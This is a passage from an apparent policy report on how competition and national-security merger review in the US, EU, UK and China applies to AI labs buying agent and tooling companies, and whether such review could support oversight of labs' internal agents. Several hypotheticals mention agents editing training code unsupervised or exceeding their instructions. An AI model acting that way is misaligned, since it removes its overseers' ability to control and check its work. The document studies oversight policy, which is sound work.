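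The largest deal under examination since July is Nvidia's purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nvidia announced it on September 3 for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the site hosts more than 3 million models and that more than 18 million developers use it. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services.

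By October 29 the department had not announced a challenge or a second request, and Nvidia expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The same investigation covers Nvidia's earlier purchases of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, which makes software for scheduling jobs on supercomputers. The investigation began under President Biden, so it does not by itself show a change of policy. A department spokesperson declined to discuss the case with Reuters but said the department would continue to prioritize the development of superintelligence.

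Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but the review of its deals matters for labs' purchases. A challenge to its purchase of Hugging Face would show that the department worries about deals for shared tools that AI developers depend on. OpenAI's purchases of Pierre's code storage and Promptfoo's testing tools raise a similar concern on a much smaller scale.

### Europe's sales tests and the Run:ai dispute

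The European Commission can prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition in the EU. Its notification rules depend on the companies' sales, whereas the US rules start with the size of the deal. The main test requires the companies to have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion a year, and at least two of them to have EU sales of more than €250 million each. An alternative test has lower thresholds but still requires at least two of the companies to have more than €100 million each in EU sales. A lab could therefore pay $60 billion for an agent company with €80 million of EU sales and not have to notify the Commission. Germany and Austria have their own rules, based partly on the price, that can require notification of such a deal.

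The Commission had tried to review smaller deals by inviting national authorities to refer them, even if those authorities could not review the deals themselves. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled this out in a case about Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests. Some countries have since relied on national laws that let them review deals below the normal thresholds.

Italy used such a power when Nvidia bought Run:ai, and then passed the case to the Commission. The Commission accepted it and cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still went to court to challenge the Commission's right to examine the deal. The court held a hearing in March 2026, and Goodwin expected a judgment later that year. If Nvidia wins, some small AI purchases will escape EU review unless a national authority examines them itself. If the Commission wins, a lab that buys a small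 tool company can't be sure that low sales will keep the deal from Commission review.

### A shield for start-up deals and its exceptions

On December 7, 2026, the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which will apply to deals notified from January 1, 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) notes that they include the Commission's first guidance on possible killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving start-ups and research projects. The guidelines explain how the Commission will judge the deals it reviews, but they do not change which deals companies have to notify.

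Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* explains how the shield's conditions in the April draft fit together. If a start-up's unfinished product would compete with something the buyer already sells, the shield applies when the companies' market share, alone or combined, is no more than 40% and at least three other firms have independent research projects with similar potential. A buyer that doesn't meet these conditions can still use the shield if it is neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper, the EU's term for a large platform with special duties under the Digital Markets Act. Other limits apply when the overlap is between two unfinished projects, or when one company supplies the other.

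The draft would treat the labs differently. SpaceXAI, whose coding agent was behind its rivals', could have bought a start-up with an unfinished coding tool and used the exception for followers. Anthropic could not have used that exception if Claude Code led its market with a 54% share. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are gatekeepers, and commentators disagree about whether gatekeepers can use the shield. Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) describes them as excluded altogether, while Wolters Kluwer at one point reads the draft as letting them use it if they meet the two ordinary conditions.

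This distinction between leaders and followers broadly matches the economic models, in which a leading lab has more reason to shelve a rival's product. But Wolters Kluwer warns that strict treatment of gatekeepers could weaken competition in markets where they are the newcomers. For example, Google might need to buy a coding start-up to catch up with Anthropic. The shield would also have been of little use for Cursor, which was not a small company with an unfinished project.

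The draft pairs the shield with entrenchment, a stricter theory for dominant buyers. Under this theory, a deal can be harmful if it gives a dominant firm assets that make its position harder to challenge, even if the firm doesn't plan to cut off or mistreat anyone. Under the usual foreclosure theory, the Commission has to show that the merged firm could harm its rivals and would have an incentive to.

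The idea comes from the Commission's 2023 decision to stop Booking from buying eTraveli, an agency that mostly sold flights. Booking had 60% to 70% of the online travel agency market for hotels in Europe. The EU's General Court upheld the decision on September 9, 2026. According to *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026), the court accepted that a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point could be enough to block a deal, because the harm lay in preserving a market that was already weak. An appeal was still possible when Schrepel wrote, five days after the judgment.

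For AI, entrenchment would matter most if one lab dominated coding agents and then bought something its rivals needed, such as a popular service for storing and testing code. The Commission would first have to show that the lab was dominant, which would be difficult while Codex, Claude Code and several independent agents compete. The Commission's record also suggests that few deals are at risk. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions.

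### Britain and the Inflection hires

Companies don't have to report mergers in the UK, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate any that meet its tests. It investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million in a deal that included access to its models. In September 2024 the CMA decided that hiring the team and licensing the models together amounted to a merger under UK law. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

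The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but national authorities withdrew their requests for a review after the Illumina ruling. So an acquihire can count as a merger in Europe, but an authority still needs jurisdiction to review it. In the US, it is unsettled whether such a deal requires a merger filing.

### Four ways to get an agent

The table applies these rules to four ways in which a large lab could get a better agent or tool.

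| What the lab does | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an agent company for $60 billion | Must file and wait | Must notify if European sales are high enough | The CMA can review it |
| Buys a small tool company for $60 million | No filing, though a later challenge is possible | Usually no notification, though some countries can call it in | Review is possible but unlikely |
| Hires the core team and takes a non-exclusive licence | Usually no filing, though the agencies can investigate | Can count as a merger, but needs high enough sales or a call-in | Can count as a merger |
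| Builds its own agent | No merger to review | No merger to review | No merger to review |

The rules most reliably cover purchases like Cursor's, which the public would have heard about anyway. A low-priced deal can still be important, and buyers can exploit the threshold, as some drug companies appear to have done by keeping their purchases just below it. OpenAI's purchase of Neptune is an example of a deal that might go unseen. OpenAI reportedly paid less than $400 million, so the purchase may not have needed a US filing if Neptune had few assets. Yet it did more than most of the 13 purchases to move AI R&D tooling inside a lab.

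Authorities depend on press reports and complaints to learn about acquihires. Those sources are enough to alert them to a $20 billion deal with a famous founder, but officials might never hear about a lab hiring eight engineers from a company that tests agents. Even if they did, they would have trouble proving harm.

When a lab builds its own agent, there is no merger for authorities to review, however widely the lab uses the agent internally. Competition law can still apply to how the lab treats its rivals. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back into WhatsApp for free while it investigates whether Meta abused its position by shutting them out. A lab that withheld its models from other agent companies could face a similar case even if it had acquired no one. But the order against Meta rests on the Commission's provisional finding that Meta dominates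 messaging in Europe, and the Commission would have to show that the lab was similarly dominant in AI models.

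## What merger review could do about oversight

A competition authority reviewing a lab's purchase of an agent company can demand changes only if the deal threatens competition, and the changes have to address that threat. If officials learned during the review that the lab planned to let the acquired agent edit its training code unsupervised, they could require supervision as a condition of approval only if they could show that the lack of it would harm competition.

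The FTC explained this limit in 2007, when it closed its investigation of Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which made software for placing online advertisements. Critics feared that Google would combine the two companies' data about people's browsing. The majority replied in the *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* that the agency had no authority to impose conditions unrelated to antitrust, and that privacy rules for a single company could damage competition. On the same day, FTC staff proposed privacy principles for the whole industry. One of the five commissioners dissented and suggested that the agency could have used its other legal powers to address privacy.

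One can argue that a safety problem is also a competition problem by treating safety as part of a product's quality, or by treating an independent testing tool as something that rivals need.

### Safety as a form of quality

Merger law counts higher prices and worse quality as harms. In the DoubleClick case, the FTC checked whether the deal would weaken competition on privacy and found no good evidence that it would.

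The same argument had more success in Europe. In *Mergers*, its 2016 announcement on Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, the European Commission accepted that privacy can count in merger review if consumers see it as an important part of quality and the merging firms compete on it. The Commission concluded that professional social networks did compete on privacy. It worried that Microsoft could use Windows and Office to push aside networks that protected users' privacy better than LinkedIn did. But the conditions it agreed to contained no privacy rules. Microsoft promised that for five years it would let competing networks connect to Office and let computer makers leave LinkedIn off their machines.

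Coding agents could fit this argument, because a bank may well choose an agent for its audit logs or for how rarely it deletes files. A lab's internal memo about improving its logs after losing three banks to an independent company would be good evidence. If the lab then bought that company, an authority could argue that customers would get worse logs. Judging by the LinkedIn case, the remedy would probably be to keep another careful competitor in business, rather than to tell the lab how to run its agents.

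The argument is much weaker for internal deployment. Customers don't buy the agents that a lab's researchers use, and they can't compare labs on internal conduct they can't see. An authority would need evidence that this conduct wins or loses a lab customers, and there is little so far.

### Testing tools that rivals need

The best precedent for protecting an independent tester is a 1996 shipbuilding merger. Litton, one of two companies that built Aegis destroyers for the US Navy, agreed to buy PRC for $425 million. PRC was the programme's only engineering adviser, and it wrote technical specifications, evaluated bids and assessed the builders' performance. Litton would therefore have owned the company that assessed its rival. The FTC (1996) made Litton give up the advisory contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Litton Agrees to Drop Contract* (1996) valued that contract at $40 million, less than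 a tenth of the price of PRC, so the condition left most of the deal intact.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo also gave a company control of a tool that tests its competitors' products. But developers can choose another testing tool or copy Promptfoo's open-source code, whereas the Navy had only one adviser in the Litton case. An authority would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic or Google depended on Promptfoo. Its case would be stronger if large customers or a regulator accepted only one company's test results. Litton also settled, so the FTC never had to prove its theory in court.

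### Supplying rivals on equal terms

The FTC's settlement over Boeing's $8.3 billion purchase of Spirit AeroSystems is a recent model for supply conditions. Spirit makes fuselages, wings and other large aircraft parts for Boeing and for several of its competitors. The FTC feared that Boeing would raise those competitors' costs or give them worse service.

The FTC's *The Boeing Company and Spirit AeroSystems Holdings, Inc* (2025) describes different remedies for airliners and military aircraft. Boeing had to sell Airbus the parts of Spirit that supplied Airbus, and sell a Malaysian plant to another company. It could keep the military business, but had to continue supplying rival contractors and offer them Spirit's work on future aircraft without favouring itself. The FTC (2026) finalised the settlement in February.

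The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines discrimination to cover anything likely to limit, delay or degrade a rival's work, directly or indirectly, including through price or schedule. A similar definition for AI could include slow responses, low usage limits and late access to new models.

OpenAI's purchase of Neptune is the closest match among the labs' deals, because Neptune also supplied other AI developers. An order like Boeing's could have required OpenAI either to sell the part of Neptune that served outside customers or to keep serving them. The FTC would first have had to show that losing Neptune would substantially harm competition. That harm is doubtful because Neptune's customers could switch to other experiment trackers.

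When a lab buys an agent company, the lab is usually the supplier, so the condition would have to cover its models. It might require the lab to give other agent companies each new model on the same day as its own agent, with the same speed and limits. Preserving existing service would not be enough. For some of Spirit's technology, the Boeing order sets the minimum at the level of access in the 12 months before the merger agreement, and a similar minimum in AI could leave rivals with last year's models.

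Requiring a lab to treat rivals' products the same as its own would reveal little about how the lab uses its models internally. Suppose a lab gives a model to its own engineers on March 1, and to its customers and rival agent companies on June 1. The lab has treated its rivals fairly, but outsiders have learned nothing about how its engineers used the model in the three months before.

### Keeping rivals' data and testers separate

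An order can also restrict who inside the merged company sees its competitors' information. Boeing must keep information that rival contractors give Spirit away from people who could use it against those rivals. The FTC imposed similar limits in 1995, when Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta. According to the FTC, some divisions could not obtain competitors' sensitive information about satellite launchers or military aircraft from other divisions.

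If SpaceX had accepted a firewall condition when it bought Cursor, it might have had to keep OpenAI's prompts and outputs away from the engineers who train Grok. That would have required access controls, staff training and records of who opened the data. OpenAI's December supply agreement with SpaceX may already do something similar, since OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for its models' outputs. But even with a firewall, engineers who change teams would still know where a rival's model fails.

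A firewall protects competitors by limiting who sees information, so it does not by itself give the public more information. The access records could show whether the lab had used customers' work to train a model, but normally only the authority and its monitor would see them.

For a testing tool to be independent, the lab that bought it would have to sell it or keep the tool's staff strictly separate from its own. There is precedent for requiring a sale. When Lockheed Martin bought Loral in 1996, the FTC made it divest an engineering contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (*In the Matter of Lockheed Martin Corporation*). A milder order could have let OpenAI keep Promptfoo but barred its model developers from seeing unreleased tests. Either condition would make product tests more trustworthy, but outsiders would learn about internal agents only if the tester had access to them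 and could publish its findings.

### Notice of later deals and an outside monitor

An authority can use a merger settlement to learn about a company's later purchases. In 2021 the FTC settled a case over dialysis clinics by requiring their operator, DaVita, to get the agency's approval for any further clinic purchase in Utah for ten years. For a lab, a milder order could require only notice of later purchases of agent and tool companies, including purchases too small for an ordinary filing. The order would have to cover acquihires, in which a lab hires a company's team and licenses its technology, or the lab could use one to avoid giving notice.

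Europe already has a version of this duty that does not depend on a previous merger. Under the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers such as Meta and Alphabet must tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital businesses even if the ordinary rules don't require it. Extending the duty to other labs would be difficult under the current law. Goodwin reports that the Commission's April review of the Act left open whether generative AI should be added to the services that can make a company a gatekeeper.

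Advance notice would have alerted officials to OpenAI's purchase of Neptune, but not to what OpenAI researchers' agents did afterwards.

An outside monitor would see the most. In the Boeing settlement, an independent firm paid by Boeing monitors the airliner part and has full access to relevant staff, information and facilities. A compliance officer appointed by a senior defence official oversees the military part, and can interview employees, inspect sites, demand documents and hire advisers at Boeing's expense. The settlement ends after ten years.

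These powers resemble what an AI inspector would need, but the monitor and the officer can use them only to check compliance with the order. A monitor checking whether a lab delayed its rivals' access to a model might find that the lab's engineers had been using the model unsupervised for months. Unless that broke the order, the monitor would have no authority to investigate further. Boeing's monitor reports to the FTC under confidentiality rules, so the public might never hear about such a finding.

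### How well promises about conduct have worked

The FTC (2017) studied its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and reported fairly favourable results. Every sale of an ongoing business in its 50 case studies succeeded, as did most sales of smaller packages of assets. The remedies for vertical mergers also achieved their goals, but the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that these made up only four of the 89 orders in the full study. Four successes are weak evidence about the kind of remedy most relevant to labs, especially since the FTC was evaluating its own orders.

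FTC chair Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called rules of conduct disfavoured because they are often difficult or impossible to enforce and turn the agency into a supervisor of individual firms. Required sales of assets can fail too. When Albertsons bought Safeway, the buyer of many of the stores it had to sell went bankrupt, and Albertsons bought some of them back cheaply. The order in Boeing's case prohibits the company from buying back what it sold.

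About six months after Ferguson's statement, the FTC accepted the conduct rules for Boeing's military business. They might work there partly because the Defense Department is a powerful customer with its own engineers and a strong interest in catching favouritism, whereas agent companies have no comparable protector.

Even in defence, conduct rules have not always prevented trouble. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, which makes rocket motors. According to the law firm McDermott, the FTC let Northrop keep the motor business but required it to supply rival missile makers. A year later Boeing dropped out of a competition to build nuclear missiles, complaining that Northrop's control of the motors gave it an unfair advantage and that Northrop had been slow to agree on protecting Boeing's information. Northrop won the contract unopposed. The case shows how much a delay can hurt a rival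 even when the supplier never refuses to sell, though it doesn't prove that the order failed, because Boeing may have had other reasons to leave.

The 2010 order that allowed Ticketmaster to merge with the concert promoter Live Nation is a clearer failure. It prohibited the merged company from punishing venues that used other ticket sellers, but the Justice Department said in 2019 that Live Nation had repeatedly done so. An AI lab could replace its models many times in the nine years between the order and that statement.

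Courts have disagreed about similar promises. Ferguson (2026), in *Eleventh-Hour Antitrust Remedy Proposals and Litigating the Fix*, cites a 2022 case in which a judge let UnitedHealth buy a health-technology company after UnitedHealth offered to sell one product and put up a data firewall. That year another judge rejected Penguin Random House's promise about internal bidding for books, saying the promise could be "broken at will". A lab's promise to treat rivals equally would need a test that someone outside the company could run, such as the one Besanson proposed.

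### Reviews on national security grounds

Some governments can object to deals for reasons other than competition. In the United States, a committee of federal agencies led by the Treasury examines foreign investment for threats to national security. The president can block a deal, and the committee can negotiate limits on access to data and require security officers or outside auditors. These requirements are much closer to safety conditions than anything in antitrust law. But the committee reviews foreign buyers, so it would have no role if OpenAI bought another American company from its American owners.

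Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers. When it took effect in 2022, buyers had to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. A deal that needs approval and closes without it is legally void. The original definition of AI covered only work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics, and on cyber security. A buyer might therefore have had to notify the government before acquiring a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, but perhaps not before acquiring the maker of an ordinary coding agent.

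The British government can also examine deals outside the mandatory fields. If it identified a risk to national security, it could in principle set conditions on who may use a powerful agent and how to secure it. But the Act requires a connection to the UK, and it covers a lab's internal use only if that use is part of the risk from the particular deal.

China has gone furthest by undoing Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus. Manus had moved its base from China to Singapore before the sale, but Beijing still claimed authority over the deal and blocked it in 2026 on national security grounds. By June, Meta had told staff to wind Manus down, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy it back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

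On August 11, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta took over on December 29. Those users had until August 23 to copy it. In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that the company was operating under its original founders.

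*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, calls the reversal rare for such a prominent international deal. The reversal shows that a determined government can separate an agent company from a lab months after a sale, though some users may lose their work. There is no public sign that China asked how Meta's staff used Manus or made either company disclose more about its agents. Manus is again an independent competitor, but it had published very little about safety before Meta bought it.

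### Objections to using merger review for safety

A merger review happens once, while a lab's agents change every few weeks. An authority could require regular reports for ten years, as the FTC did with Boeing, but it would have to decide at the start what to ask. An authority writing an order in 2024 might have asked about chatbots and missed agents that start training runs.

Merger review also doesn't cover what labs build themselves, such as OpenAI's in-house code storage. Conditions on purchases might encourage labs to build more tools privately. That would preserve an independent company, but outsiders would know no more about the lab.

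Stricter reviews could hurt small companies that need a buyer. In a 2020 survey of American start-ups that Ferguson cites, 58% called being acquired their most realistic long-term goal. Among companies backed by venture capital, 799 were acquired in 2018 and only 85 went public. These figures are a good reason not to ban purchases, but a weaker reason not to put conditions on them. A start-up that needs a lab's computing power could still sell to the lab even if the lab had to keep serving the start-up's customers, though probably at a lower price. Authorities could also be more lenient when no other buyer wants a failing company.

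Vague safety conditions would give politicians another way to favour or punish a lab. Goodwin says the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February 2026 amid reports of friction with the rest of the administration over particular cases. Goodwin also advises companies in politically sensitive industries that people outside the agency may influence the outcome of a review. If approval depended on whether a deal was "safe for AI", an official could ask a lab for an unrelated favour and call it a safety measure. Published criteria and a right to go to court would help, but a lab eager to close a deal might give in before a court could hear the case.

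### A reporting duty for every lab

A more direct approach would require every large lab to report its internal use of powerful agents and let inspectors check the records, whether or not the lab had bought an agent company. Suppose five labs each run 10,000 agent sessions a day that could change their training systems. Two of the labs then buy agent companies, whose engineers add 300 such sessions a day at each lab. A merger monitor who could examine only the acquired teams would see 600 of the 50,600 daily sessions, or about 1%, while an inspector with authority over all five labs could sample from the full 50,600.

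Kwon and Casper compare current AI rules with those for nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. The comparison supports inspecting AI systems while labs are using them, before any product reaches the public. AI inspectors would have a harder job in one respect, because there are no agreed safety measurements for a lab's agents as there are for a reactor. An initial rule could require only that a lab list the models its researchers use, the permissions those models have, and the cases in which the models exceeded their instructions.

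No researcher, authority or legislator appears to have published a detailed proposal to make AI safety conditions part of merger review, though some existing proposals come close. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system, so they would not cover a model that stays inside the lab. Stix and colleagues proposed that labs tell selected agencies what their internal systems can do. The senators who wrote to the competition agencies about acquihires asked for closer scrutiny of the deals.

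A direct duty also has drawbacks. Inspectors would learn valuable trade secrets, governments would have to hire scarce experts, and an official could still treat a disfavoured lab harshly. The duty would also need new legislation in most places, whereas merger review already exists. But competition agencies are poorly equipped for the job. The FTC has about 1,100 employees and a budget below $400 million to police mergers, monopolies and consumer fraud across most of the economy.

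The FTC can also collect information without waiting for a merger. In 2024, under a general power to study industries, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. In a similar study, it could ask labs which acquired tools they have withdrawn from sale and whether they give their own agents better access to models. The answers could show lawmakers how labs treat the tools they buy, but the FTC could not use the study to order a lab to supervise its agents.
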